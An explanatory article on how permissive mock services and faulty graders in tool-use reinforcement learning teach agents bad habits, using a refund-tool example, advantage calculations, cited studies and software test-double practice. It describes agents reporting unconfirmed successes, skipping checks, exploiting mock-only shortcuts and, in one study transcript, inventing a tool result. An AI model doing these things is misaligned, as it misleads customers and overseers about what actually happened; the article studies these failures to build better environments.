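# Permissive mock APIs and missing error states in tool-use training environments

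## Mock services and tool calls in agent training

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or changing a calendar. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function or service and give the arguments for it. The software runs each request and returns a reply, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Developers train and test many agents against mock services, which are hand-written programs that stand in for the real email provider, payment company or hospital database. Some mocks are permissive, meaning that they accept calls, or report successes, that the real service would not. An agent may pick up habits from a permissive mock, such as writing sloppy arguments or trusting reported successes without checking them, that fail once it handles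 real money or records.

### From schema to reply

The running example from here on is a small online shop's refund tool. Before a model can call the tool, a developer has to describe it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside services, defines a tool by its name, a plain-language description and a schema, along with some optional fields. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which arguments a tool takes, of what types and within what limits. For the refund tool it could look like this:

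```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order. Amounts are in cents.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount":   {"type": "integer"},
      "currency": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a customer wants a refund for order A100, which cost $45. The model writes a request that names `issue_refund` and supplies the arguments `{"order_id": "A100", "amount": 4500, "currency": "usd"}`. It does not run the function itself. According to *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the developer's code reads the tool name and arguments from the model's response, runs the matching function, and returns a result with the original request's identifier. If something goes wrong, such as a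 missing required argument or a weather service outage, the developer can put the error message in the result and set an error flag.

The agent sees only that reply. The payment company's records show whether any money moved, but the agent can check them only by making more calls.

A schema can require the amount to be a whole number, but it cannot cap the amount at what the customer paid, because that depends on the stored order. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal for the same protocol, gives the example of a flight-booking tool whose schema can fix the format of a departure date but cannot require the date to be in the future. Somebody has to write such checks as ordinary code, and they are easy to leave out of a mock service.

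### From rollout to policy update

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a program called the grader scores each attempt, and an update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns probabilities to possible next actions given everything observed so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It consists of text, tool calls and replies, and ends when the agent stops or hits a limit.

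The Klear Team at Kuaishou (2025), in *Klear-AgentForge*, gave a fairly typical recipe in full. For each task the policy produces a group of *G* rollouts. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its format is correct and it completes the task, and 0 otherwise. To decide whether the task is complete, the grader may compare the final database with the expected one or run a set of tests. Each reward then becomes an advantage, a measure of how much better that rollout did than the rest of its group:

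$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts of a refund task succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the other six, with a cap on how far one step can go. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

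The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so a malformed refund request in a successful rollout gets the same advantage as the actions around it. The formula also has no term for the real payment company. The mock replaces it completely, supplying both the replies that influence the agent's later actions and the stored data that the grader reads.

Training on single steps can partly avoid this problem. The team also did this for tasks where it knew the correct sequence of calls in advance, giving a reward of 1 only if the call matched the reference in its name and every argument. A malformed call therefore earns nothing, even if the mock would accept it. But this method needs one known right answer at each step, which many tasks do not have.

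### Why developers use mocks

Training an agent on a batch of 100 tasks, with eight rollouts per task and ten tool calls per rollout, takes 8,000 calls before a single update. On a live refund service, many of those calls would transfer real money.

Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, gave three practical reasons for mocking a company's own customer-support tools: live tools impose rate limits, risk unwanted changes to real customer data and often have no isolated test environment. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) adds that real services are usually expensive and unstable. Mocks are cheaper and faster. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, generated 1,040 task environments built on mock services for $80 in model fees, or about eight cents each. *Screen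 Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank ran a batch of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes.

Being able to reset a service matters as much as its price. Eight rollouts can be meaningfully compared only if they all start from the same order table, and a live service does not return to its earlier state after each one. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) provides mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services that save their whole database before a task and can restore it afterwards. Live services also change over time, so scores from different months stop being comparable. *MultiVerse* (2026) gives this as the reason for simulating them.

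Some developers have a second language model generate the tool's replies instead of writing a program to do it. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes such a set-up. The same call in the same situation may get a different answer each time, so the developers had to store earlier calls and replies for reuse. An ordinary program with fixed data does not have this problem.

None of these reasons requires a mock to be permissive. A program that checks an amount against an order runs about as fast, and resets just as easily, as one that does not. Mocks probably end up permissive because it takes work to find out what the real service refuses, and how. The *ClawsBench* team did that work by comparing its mocks with replies captured from real accounts, and found 11 recurring classes of bug in its own code. Nobody seems to have counted how common permissive mocks are. Long, Du and colleagues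 (2026) wrote in *LiveClawBench* that mocks in agent benchmarks typically imitate single endpoints and leave out sessions, state changes and side effects, though they were arguing for a fuller benchmark of their own. Two exceptions are the *ClawEnvKit* mocks, which return random errors on 25% of calls, and the customer-support mocks from Laskar and colleagues, which validate inputs and can simulate failures.

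### The refund tool before any repair

Here is the refund tool as a hurried developer might write it:

```python
ORDERS = {   # paid and refunded are in cents
    "A100": {"customer": "C7", "paid": 4500, "refunded": 0,    "currency": "usd"},
    "A101": {"customer": "C8", "paid": 1200, "refunded": 1200, "currency": "usd"},
}

def issue_refund(order_id=None, amount=None, currency=None, **unknown):
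    """Refund all or part of an order. Amounts are in cents."""
    return {"status": "success"}
```

The function never reads the shop's order table. The `**unknown` at the end of its argument list collects any arguments that aren't in the schema, and the function ignores them. The schema lists three required arguments, but nothing here enforces that.

Razorpay's *Create a Normal Refund* documents the equivalent call at a real payment company and lists 21 errors it can return. Razorpay's call takes a payment identifier where the shop's tool takes an order number, and it has no currency argument because the payment already has a currency.

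| Call | The mock's reply | The real service's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 4500 cents, first request | `{"status": "success"}` | A refund record with an identifier, amount, currency and a status: pending, processed or failed |
| Amount sent as the text "45.00" | `{"status": "success"}` | "The amount must be an integer." |
| Amount of 0 | `{"status": "success"}` | "Amount cannot be blank." |
| Amount of 450000, a hundred times the price | `{"status": "success"}` | "The refund amount provided is greater than amount captured." |
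| A101, already refunded in full | `{"status": "success"}` | "The payment has been fully refunded already." |
| An order that does not exist | `{"status": "success"}` | An error: the identifier "is not a valid id" |
| An extra argument, `priority` | `{"status": "success"}` | An error: the field "should not be sent" |
| A second request while the first is still running | `{"status": "success"}` | "Request failed because another payment operation is in progress." |

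Every refusal in the right-hand column has the status code 400. Stripe, another payment company, explains the convention in *Errors*: codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean the request failed given the information supplied, and codes in the 500s mean a fault on Stripe's servers. Razorpay's sample error also identifies the offending field, so the caller knows what to change.

The right response depends on the error. Razorpay advises callers to wait a few seconds and retry if another operation is running, to wait for the outcome if the payment is under dispute, and not to retry if the customer's payment method doesn't support refunds through the service. An agent that has only received `{"status": "success"}` has had no need to distinguish these cases.

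The mock oversimplifies even the first row. A real refund can start as pending, and the customer gets the money within five to seven working days. An agent that immediately says "the money is back in your account" would be wrong, even if the refund goes through normally.

The main refusals also appear in Stripe's documentation for *Create a refund*, which describes an error when the charge has already been refunded or the request exceeds the amount left to refund. Stripe does accept a currency, but only as a supported three-letter code in lowercase.

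Stripe also publishes a permissive mock, stripe-mock. It rejects unrecognised parameters and wrong types, which makes it stricter than `issue_refund`. But it stores nothing, its replies are fixed samples, and it returns a success even when a developer wants to test a particular error. Stripe recommends it only for basic sanity checks, such as whether its client libraries send the right parameters to the right address. It is adequate for that, but it would be a poor place to train a refund agent because it would accept a second refund of order A101 just as it accepted the first.

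### Five gaps

The refund tool falls short of a real service in five ways, and much larger mocks have the same gaps:

- Lenient arguments: the mock accepts missing, misspelled, mistyped or out-of-range arguments that the real service rejects.
- Unconditional success: the mock reports success whether or not the stored data allowed the action, and whether or not anything changed.
- Missing access checks: the mock requires no credentials, ignores whose order it is and sets no limit on the number of calls.
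- Missing failures: the mock never times out, never stops halfway through a job and never returns incomplete data.
- Exposed internal state: the agent can read things the real service would keep from it, such as other customers' records or the answer the grader expects.

The last one is not visible in the code above, because the function returns so little. It appears when a developer adds a `get_order` function that returns the whole row, or leaves the order table in a file the agent can open.

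The Model Context Protocol includes most of the same requirements in its rules for real servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Developers sometimes deliberately leave these features out of a mock. The training applications in *CUA-Gym* (2026) have no sign-in, and fixed stubs replace functions such as payment processing. The Nubank team acknowledged that its mocks leave backend behaviour, latency, persistent state and side effects untested. Such a disclosure helps people who read the paper but doesn't reach the agent, which reads only the tool descriptions and the replies.

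### A permissive mock and a faulty grader

An agent can score well for bad work because a permissive mock behaves differently from the real service or because a faulty grader scores the attempt incorrectly. The two problems look the same from the outside, so it is easy to fix the wrong one.

Suppose the refund mock did record refunds but didn't check amounts, and an agent refunded $4,500 on the $45 order. The mock would falsely report success, but a sound grader that compared the order table with the expected one would still give the rollout 0, so training would not reward the mistake. Now suppose the mock correctly rejected the request, but the agent told the customer that the refund went through. If the grader checked only that closing message, training would reward a false statement.

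The two faults can also occur together, and one tends to lead to the other. `issue_refund` changes no data, so a grader has no updated order table to inspect and must rely on the agent's request or the mock's reply. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports this combination in MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the tool replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark performs the change. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader then treats the success message as evidence that the change took place. None of the 150 tasks that call for a change has a grader that reads the record back.

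Fixing only the tool or only the grader would not be enough. If the tool wrote to the records, the grader would still rely on the message. If the grader checked the records but the tool still didn't change them, every agent would fail.

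## What an agent learns from a service that never refuses

The mock `issue_refund` returns `{"status": "success"}` to every call, so an agent can finish training without seeing an error. As a result, the agent may keep sending malformed calls, trust every reported success, or come to rely on shortcuts that the real payment company doesn't offer. Training only leaves the malformed calls uncorrected, but it can reward the shortcuts.

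### Malformed calls that nothing corrects

Suppose a customer wants $45 back on order A100 and the policy produces eight rollouts. Five send the amount as text, `"4500"`, and three send it as a number, `4500`. The rollouts are otherwise identical, and each tries the refund only once. The grader gives a reward of 1 if the tool reports success and 0 otherwise.

With the permissive mock, all eight rollouts receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, but training code usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The agent keeps sending text about five times in eight.

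A strict mock would answer the five text amounts as Razorpay does, with an error saying that the amount must be an integer. Now three rollouts earn 1 and five earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{number}} = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{text}} = \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

| Rollouts | Reward, permissive mock | Advantage, permissive mock | Reward, strict mock | Advantage, strict mock |
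|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that send text | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Three that send a number | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.29 |

The update now makes the number more likely and the text less likely. If a fraction *p* of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each failure has an advantage of −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). A valid call that appears in only one of eight rollouts therefore has a larger advantage, about +2.65.

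A strict mock still can't correct a habit that never varies. If all eight rollouts send the amount as text, all eight earn 0 and the advantages are zero again. A policy that sends a number 1% of the time will produce at least one valid call in only about 8% of its groups of eight. Error messages can help, because an agent with turns left can read that the amount must be an integer and resend it correctly. All eight rollouts might then earn 1, and the advantages would again be zero, but the agent can evidently recover, and its habit would waste one call on the real service.

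Real groups are also messier than this one, because rollouts succeed and fail for reasons unrelated to the amount. If the permissive mock accepts everything but the grader also checks what the agent told the customer, four of the five text rollouts might pass and only one of the three number rollouts. Each pass then has an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The text rollouts total about +1.81 and the number rollouts −1.81, so the update favours text by chance. Other groups will push the opposite way, and over a long run these effects should roughly cancel out, but nothing pulls the policy back towards the valid format.

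Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example rollouts word for word, can make the problem worse. If a developer saves the successful rollouts from the permissive mock as examples, five of the eight will show the wrong format, and the model will learn to copy it.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* includes a general version of the zero-advantage problem:

$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right] \right\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right\rVert^2}\; \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\left[A(s,a)\right]}$$

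Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, and the left-hand side is the size of the expected update. If the advantage hardly varies between the actions the policy might take, the update must be small. The developers were worried about small updates caused by instructions so detailed that every rollout came out nearly the same. A permissive mock has the same effect even when the rollouts differ, because it gives them all the same outcome.

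Some experimental evidence suggests that malformed calls persist when nothing penalises them, though it comes from changing the reward and not the mock. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on mock services that a language model had written. They ended a rollout at its first format error and gave it a reward of −1. Format errors included invented tool names, arguments that didn't fit the schema, and breaches of the developers' own rules, such as leaving out the reasoning before a call. With the penalty, the error rate soon fell to a low level. Without it, the rate was still above 20% after 50 updates, and task completion levelled off below 40%. The error rate covers all format errors, so it doesn't show the effect on bad arguments alone, but the result suggests that a reward for finishing the task may not be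 enough to eliminate format errors.

The same penalty would work on the refund example, even with the permissive mock. Three rewards of 1 and five of −1 give the same advantages as the strict mock, +1.29 and −0.77, because the normalisation removes the scale of the rewards. So a developer can correct argument formats through the grader without changing the mock. But the agent's rollout ends at the mistake, so it gets no practice in reading an error and trying again.

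### Success taken for granted

After issuing a refund, a careful agent might call `get_order` to check whether the refunded amount has changed. If the grader relies on the tool's message, that call cannot raise the score.

Training on a mock that never refuses can easily make an agent check its results less often. Suppose eight rollouts all issue a refund successfully, four of them make a second call to check its status, and the developer deducts 0.01 per tool call to discourage waste. The four that check score 0.98 and the others score 0.99. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 for the rollouts that check and +1 for the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.01 about as large a signal as the difference between success and failure. Training will therefore remove the check. That is the right result within the mock, where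 the check is a wasted call, but on the real service a refund can start as pending and fail later, so the check is well worth the extra call.

An agent has a reason to check reported successes only if some of them turn out to be provisional or wrong. Making the mock API reject bad arguments would not give it that reason.

In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes a version of this problem. She has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and writes from about five years of reading rollouts. She reports that some training environments return a default value when a call takes too long, instead of the error they should return. The model then learns that certain actions "always succeed instantly" and never learns to retry. Her account is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, but it is testimony rather than measurement, since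 she names no model and gives no counts or comparison runs.

She advises against filling an environment with random failures. Instead, it should stop as soon as its own code fails, so that developers can discard the episode before it reaches a training update. She treats a failure rate above 5% as a sign that the environment needs fixing before the model does. For the refund mock, this means training on timeouts that the payment company would produce and excluding crashes caused by bugs in the mock, even though the two look alike in a log.

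### Shortcuts that exist only in the mock

Suppose a version of the refund mock does record refunds, but its developer forgot to remove a testing function, `mark_refunded`, from the agent's tool list. The function takes an order number and marks the whole order as refunded. In two of eight rollouts the agent uses `mark_refunded`, and both succeed. In the other six it uses `issue_refund`, and three fail because the agent calculates the wrong amount.

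Five successes in eight again give an advantage of +0.77 for each success and −1.29 for each failure. The two `mark_refunded` rollouts total +1.55 and the six `issue_refund` rollouts −1.55. The accidental preference for text amounts should cancel out over a long run, but this one doesn't, because `mark_refunded` works better in the mock. The more the agent uses it, the less practice it gets in working out amounts. After deployment the function is gone, and the agent has to work out amounts with hardly any training in doing so.

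An agent can also take a shortcut by skipping a step that the mock doesn't require. `issue_refund` accepts a call with no order number, so an agent can refund a customer without looking up the order. If the developer limits turns or penalizes each call, skipping the look-up becomes the better strategy.

Auriel W also lists this failure, calling it "action space drift". Some environments offer actions that production lacks, which the model learns to rely on, and others hide actions that production has, which the model never discovers. She again gives no figures. Li and colleagues, who built the ClawEnvKit mocks, similarly warn that an agent may score well on their benchmark and still fail on real services if it has learned to exploit the mocks' predictability. They offer this as a limitation and did not test for it.

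### Replies that never arrive

Some gaps have nothing to do with rewards. Wang and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to increase roughly as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A^{(k)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(k)} \mid h_t^{(k)}\right)\right]$$

As before, *G* is the group size and *A* is the advantage; *h* is what the agent has seen before it takes action *a*. The sum covers only histories that occurred in some rollout. If the mock never returns "rate limit exceeded", no history contains that error, so no term in the sum changes how likely the agent is to respond to it by waiting, retrying at once, or telling the customer that the money is on its way.

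An agent can't practise handling rate-limit errors on a mock API that never returns them, however long the training lasts. If the mock returned one on 1% of calls, the agent would get about 80 chances to practise in a batch of 8,000 calls.

An agent that never encountered a rate limit in training may still handle one well, because language models see a great deal of text about rate limits in pretraining. But training on ordinary refunds will also change how the agent responds to a rate limit, for better or worse, because the same parameters control both behaviours, and nobody will have checked the result.

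Strong models seem to recover from simple errors. Li and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on mocks that return errors at random, and all eight got the top score for recovery. The test was easy because it counted an error as recovered if the same action succeeded within the next five logged calls, and since the errors were random, retrying was usually enough. Recovery is harder when a tool stays broken or returns nothing.

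### The OpenAgent study

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied those harder cases in an experiment called OpenAgent. They built a sandbox with 12 tools and a database of places in Beijing, replacing the names and phone numbers with made-up ones so that the model couldn't answer from memory. One tool turns a name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and others calculate distances or ticket prices. Each question took one to six steps to answer. The 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples came from separate sets of places.

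The team trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations in which every call worked, and the other by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for correct format. The reinforcement learning sandbox returned basic error codes when a call failed, so it was not a mock that always reports success. But the team designed the rewards assuming that every question had an answer, and they kept every kind of disruption used in the test out of the training data.

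The original model answered about 29% of ordinary test questions correctly, the supervised version 82% and the reinforcement-learning version 91%. The researchers then broke one tool at a time and supplied a substitute that did the same job. In one test the broken tool returned a message that it was unavailable, and in another it returned an empty reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training.

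| Broken tool | Training method | Both tools work | Error message | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Supervised | 81 | 59 | 58 |
| Distance | Reinforcement | 89 | 73 | 69 |
| Coordinates | Supervised | 82 | 61 | 62 |
| Coordinates | Reinforcement | 90 | 76 | 68 |
| Ticket price | Supervised | 82 | 46 | 46 |
| Ticket price | Reinforcement | 89 | 54 | 50 |

Every score fell by at least 14 points, although a working substitute was always available. The supervised agent did about equally badly with an error message and with an empty reply, which suggests that it made little use of the replies. The reinforcement-learning agent did somewhat better with an error message than with an empty reply.

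The researchers also scored how readily the agents gave up on a broken tool. The score is 1 if the agent moves on after a single failed attempt, and it shrinks quickly with each repeat. With error messages, the original model scored 0.33, 0.80 and 0.58 on the distance, coordinates and ticket-price tools. Supervised training cut these scores to 0.01, 0.21 and 0.04. Reinforcement learning raised the distance score to 0.44 but lowered the other two to 0.52 and 0.15. Only 21–25% of the original model's answers in this test were correct, but it was often more willing than the trained models to try something else. Training on tools that always work can apparently weaken a sensible response that the model already had, which is probably the study's most useful result for anyone who builds mocks.

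When the error message named the substitute, however, the reinforcement-learning agent answered 89%, 90% and 89% of questions correctly, almost as many as when nothing was broken. The supervised agent answered only 58%, 65% and 49% correctly. Neither had practised this kind of redirection, so an agent can sometimes handle a reply that never appeared in training, at least when the reply contains the solution.

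The next experiment used a broken tool with no substitute, so the only right response was to say that the task couldn't be done. The original model did so 12.2% of the time, and the supervised agent between 0.0% and 0.3% of the time at every training stage checked. The reinforcement-learning agent also did so too rarely. In one transcript, the supervised agent gave a distance of 10,343.2 as though the tool had calculated it. The reinforcement-learning agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres, though in another transcript it correctly declined to answer.

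Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what each agent encountered in training. In the supervised demonstrations, every reply confirmed the plan, so training did not encourage the model to attend to replies. Reinforcement learning exposed the agent to errors, but it rewarded answering and never rewarded declining to answer. This explanation is plausible and fits the refund example well, but it remains a hypothesis for the reinforcement-learning agent because the team didn't retrain it with a reward for declining. The comparison between the two agents also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing errors, since the training methods differ in many other ways.

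To check whether the artificial sandbox had caused these results, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap. They rebuilt the training and test data from its real replies and trained both agents again. The same patterns appeared, which suggests that the sandbox wasn't the cause, although only one of the 12 tools was live and the researchers still had to stage the failures.

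An agent trained on a live service that happens to work gets no more practice with failures than one trained on a mock that always works, so this lack of practice is not a reason to avoid mocks in particular. A developer who replaces a mock `issue_refund` with a connection to the real payment company, but trains only on refunds that go through, may gain very little.

To fix this, the team altered 30% of the supervised training data. Some of the altered examples showed an unexpected reply followed by a sensible recovery, some showed a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some gave tools new names and descriptions. By the end of training, the refusal rate on impossible tasks had risen from 0.2% to 99.6%. The agent had not simply learned to refuse everything, since its accuracy on the team's hardest solvable tests stayed within ten points of normal.

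The researchers also tried each kind of altered example on its own. Refusal examples alone brought the refusal rate to 99.2% but left the agent poor at following redirections. Recovery examples alone fixed most of the redirection problem but left the refusal rate at 1.7%, so practice in working around a broken tool did not teach the agent when to stop. If this holds more widely, a mock needs to include each kind of failure that the agent should handle. The researchers tested the remedy only with supervised training.

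### Agents that improved on imperfect mocks

Li and colleagues argue that mocks are a sufficient proxy for real services, but their claim is about evaluating agents, not training them, and it concerns mocks that return errors on a quarter of calls. A mock can reasonably stand in for a real service if its replies match as well as its interface, because an agent sees only tool names, schemas and replies. Those replies include refusals. A mock `issue_refund` could have exactly the right name and argument types and still report success in the seven cases where Razorpay returns an error.

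As part of their defence, they looked for agents that made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4. They inspected all 52 cases and concluded that the grader had never penalised a valid alternative solution. This is reassuring about good work that gets a low score, but the check couldn't have found bad work that gets a high score, which is the error a permissive mock causes.

Transfer results are a more serious challenge. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 mock services, called Agent World Model, deliberately without authentication, and trained agents on 526 of them. A language model reviewed 100 of the services and found at least one bug in 74, while a second reviewer found bugs in 83. Manual inspection traced 44% of the bugs to unhandled edge cases, such as missing checks for empty or out-of-range inputs. Many of these mocks were therefore permissive in places, but the agents still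 improved.

All the models improved on all three benchmarks: BFCLv3, which covers a wide range of tool calls; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and MCP-Universe, which uses real servers. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, and from 6.7 to 11.2 on MCP-Universe. The MCP-Universe gains matter most here because they show some transfer beyond simulated tools, although the scores are still low.

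These results don't show that permissiveness is harmless. The researchers excluded the MCP-Universe tasks that need authenticated access to GitHub or Notion, where an agent trained without sign-in might have struggled. Training also penalised badly formatted calls with a −1 reward, regardless of what the mocks accepted. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse in one category of BFCLv3, resistance to hallucination, falling from 76.4 to 70.8. The researchers suspect that the format reward caused this drop, because it encouraged tool use and penalised refusals. The other two models hardly changed in that category. The researchers regard access-control training as a prerequisite for production use.

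A comparison in the same study counts against the matching-interface argument. The researchers trained other agents on the same tasks and tool lists, but GPT-5 generated the tools' replies instead of code and a database. Those agents scored lower on every benchmark at every model size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 52.5 against 65.9 on BFCLv3, 31.3 against 33.5 on τ²-bench and 6.2 against 11.2 on MCP-Universe. The interface was the same, so the difference must come from how the replies were produced. The researchers attribute it to the more consistent data in their coded mocks. Strictness may also have contributed, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

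Yet agents can learn a lot even from tools with no code behind them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* reports on a model trained on 15,096 synthetic tool-use tasks, in which a second language model generated all the tool replies, plus about 4,000 maths and search problems. Its τ²-bench score rose from 15.0 to 34.5 on airline tasks, from 8.8 to 38.2 on telecoms and from 32.5 to 57.2 on retail. τ²-bench provides its own simulated environment, so these gains show that skills carried over from one set of mocks to another, which qualifies the "real skills" of the title.

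A further test in that study suggests that the gains came from making the agent ask questions. The developers had hidden important details from the agent, so that it had to ask a simulated user for them. When they put those details back into the instructions, the scores dropped to 22.0 for airline tasks, 28.9 for telecoms and 35.3 for retail. Training on the maths and search problems alone had given 22.0, 26.1 and 38.2, so without the hidden details the synthetic tools added almost nothing. The same mechanism lets an agent on the refund mock go without checking its refunds, because that environment never makes checking necessary. The developers also gave a reward of zero to any rollout containing a forbidden action, so the grader was strict even though the tools were permissive.

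In the transfer results, agents trained on flawed mocks get better at choosing tools and planning a series of calls, so permissive mocks seem unlikely to ruin agents in general. The damage is more likely limited to what the mock leaves out, such as an expired login or a second refund of the same order, and a benchmark average could easily hide it.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained the same agent on a lenient and a strict version of one mock, so the claim that permissive mocks cause bad habits rests on a mechanism and indirect evidence. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, since identical rewards arithmetically produce zero advantages. How often this matters is much less clear. If a strong model already sends the amount as a number in all eight rollouts, the strict and permissive mocks give it the same advantages.

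The experiment would not be hard to run with the refund tool. Both versions would record refunds in the order table, but only the strict one would refuse text amounts, excessive amounts and repeat refunds. One agent would train on each version, with the same starting model, tasks, number of updates and grader. Both would then attempt new tasks on the strict version, and the researchers would count malformed calls, attempted double refunds and false reports of success. A third agent could train on the lenient version with a penalty for malformed calls, to separate the effect of being corrected from the effect of reading error messages. If all three did equally well, developers could worry less about lenient argument checking for models of that strength and spend the time on tools that break.

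## What software engineers learned from test doubles

Programmers were testing payment software against stand-ins, or test doubles, long before anyone trained an agent on one. They found a similar problem, in that a program could pass every test against the stand-in and then fail on its first real refund. Software engineers have since named the kinds of stand-in, gathered some evidence about how people use them, and developed habits for keeping them accurate. Most of those habits apply to agent training, but a permissive stand-in can do more harm there than in testing because training changes the agent's behavior.

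### Five kinds of test double

*Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007) calls any such stand-in a test double, after the stunt double in a film. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (Fowler, 2007) lists the five kinds Meszaros defines. The last column gives examples for the shop's refund tool.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a required slot and is never used | A blank customer record passed to a function that reads only the order |
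| Stub | Gives canned answers | A refund function that always reports success |
| Spy | Gives canned answers and records the calls it receives | The same function, keeping a list of refund requests |
| Mock | Checks the calls it receives against expectations set in advance | A function that fails the test unless it receives one request for 4500 cents |
| Fake | Works, but takes shortcuts that make it unsuitable for real use | A function that keeps its own order table and refuses a second refund |

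In everyday speech programmers call all five "mocks", and the "mock services" of agent training follow that loose usage. In Meszaros's terms, the shop's `issue_refund` is a stub. More precisely it is a Responder, a stub that returns valid answers, as opposed to a Saboteur, which returns errors. Here is the tool as a Saboteur, followed by a fake that uses the same order table as before:

```python
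# Stub (Saboteur): always an error
def issue_refund(**arguments):
    return {"error": "Another payment operation is in progress."}

# Fake: a small working version
def issue_refund(order_id=None, amount=None, currency=None, **unknown):
    order = ORDERS.get(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return {"error": "No such order."}
    if amount > order["paid"] - order["refunded"]:
        return {"error": "The amount exceeds what is left to refund."}
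    order["refunded"] += amount
    return {"status": "success"}
```

The fake keeps state between calls. If an agent refunds order A100 in full and then tries again, the second call fails because the first one changed the table. The Clean Code Blog (2014) describes the difference as "business behavior", which a fake has and other kinds of test double lack.

This fake now refuses three of the seven calls that Razorpay refuses: the excessive amount, the repeat refund and the unknown order. It still ignores extra arguments and accepts an amount of 0. It also accepts negative amounts, and it crashes if the amount is text.

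A fake can be strict and still be fast. Meszaros describes an in-memory database for testing a flight-booking program. The database checks its arguments and refuses to add an airport that already exists. On one project, replacing the real database with in-memory tables made the tests run 50 times faster.

### How a test can pass on a wrong belief

Suppose a programmer at the shop writes ordinary refund code, with no agent involved, and believes that the payment company counts in dollars. It actually counts in cents. The programmer writes this function and a test for it, using Python's standard mocking library:

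```python
def refund_order(order_id, payments):
    dollars = ORDERS[order_id]["paid"] // 100
    return payments.refund(order_id, dollars)

def test_refund_order():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.refund.return_value = {"status": "success"}
    reply = refund_order("A100", payments)
    assert reply == {"status": "success"}
    payments.refund.assert_called_once_with("A100", 45)
```

The function sends 45 because the programmer thinks 45 means $45. The mock expects 45 for the same reason and is programmed to report success, so the test passes. In production, the payment company refunds 45 cents and also reports success, and the customer complains.

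The test shows only that the programmer was consistent. A hundred more tests based on the same belief would also pass. A fake might not help either, because the same programmer would probably write one that counts in dollars.

An assumption that was correct when a mock was written can go out of date. Golick (2010), in *On Mocks and Mockist Testing*, describes the usual complaint about "over-mocking", that tests still pass after a component's interface changes because they use a mock of the old one. *Working without mocks*, by quii, makes the same point about any double that encodes its author's assumptions.

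Checking calls instead of results adds to the problem. In "Test Doubles," a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Trenk and Bly point out that if a test only confirms that a program called `database.save(item)`, the tester still has to assume that the database saved the item. They prefer tests that read the item back. Grading in MedAgentBench relies on the same assumption about patients' records.

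### What developers replace, and why

In *To Mock or Not To Mock?*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2017) manually classified 2,178 dependencies (components that a piece of code relies on) in four Java systems that routinely use the mocking library Mockito. The systems' developers had mocked databases, web services and other external dependencies 68–72% of the time, but classes containing the system's own business rules only 36% of the time. The developers almost never mocked Java's built-in libraries.

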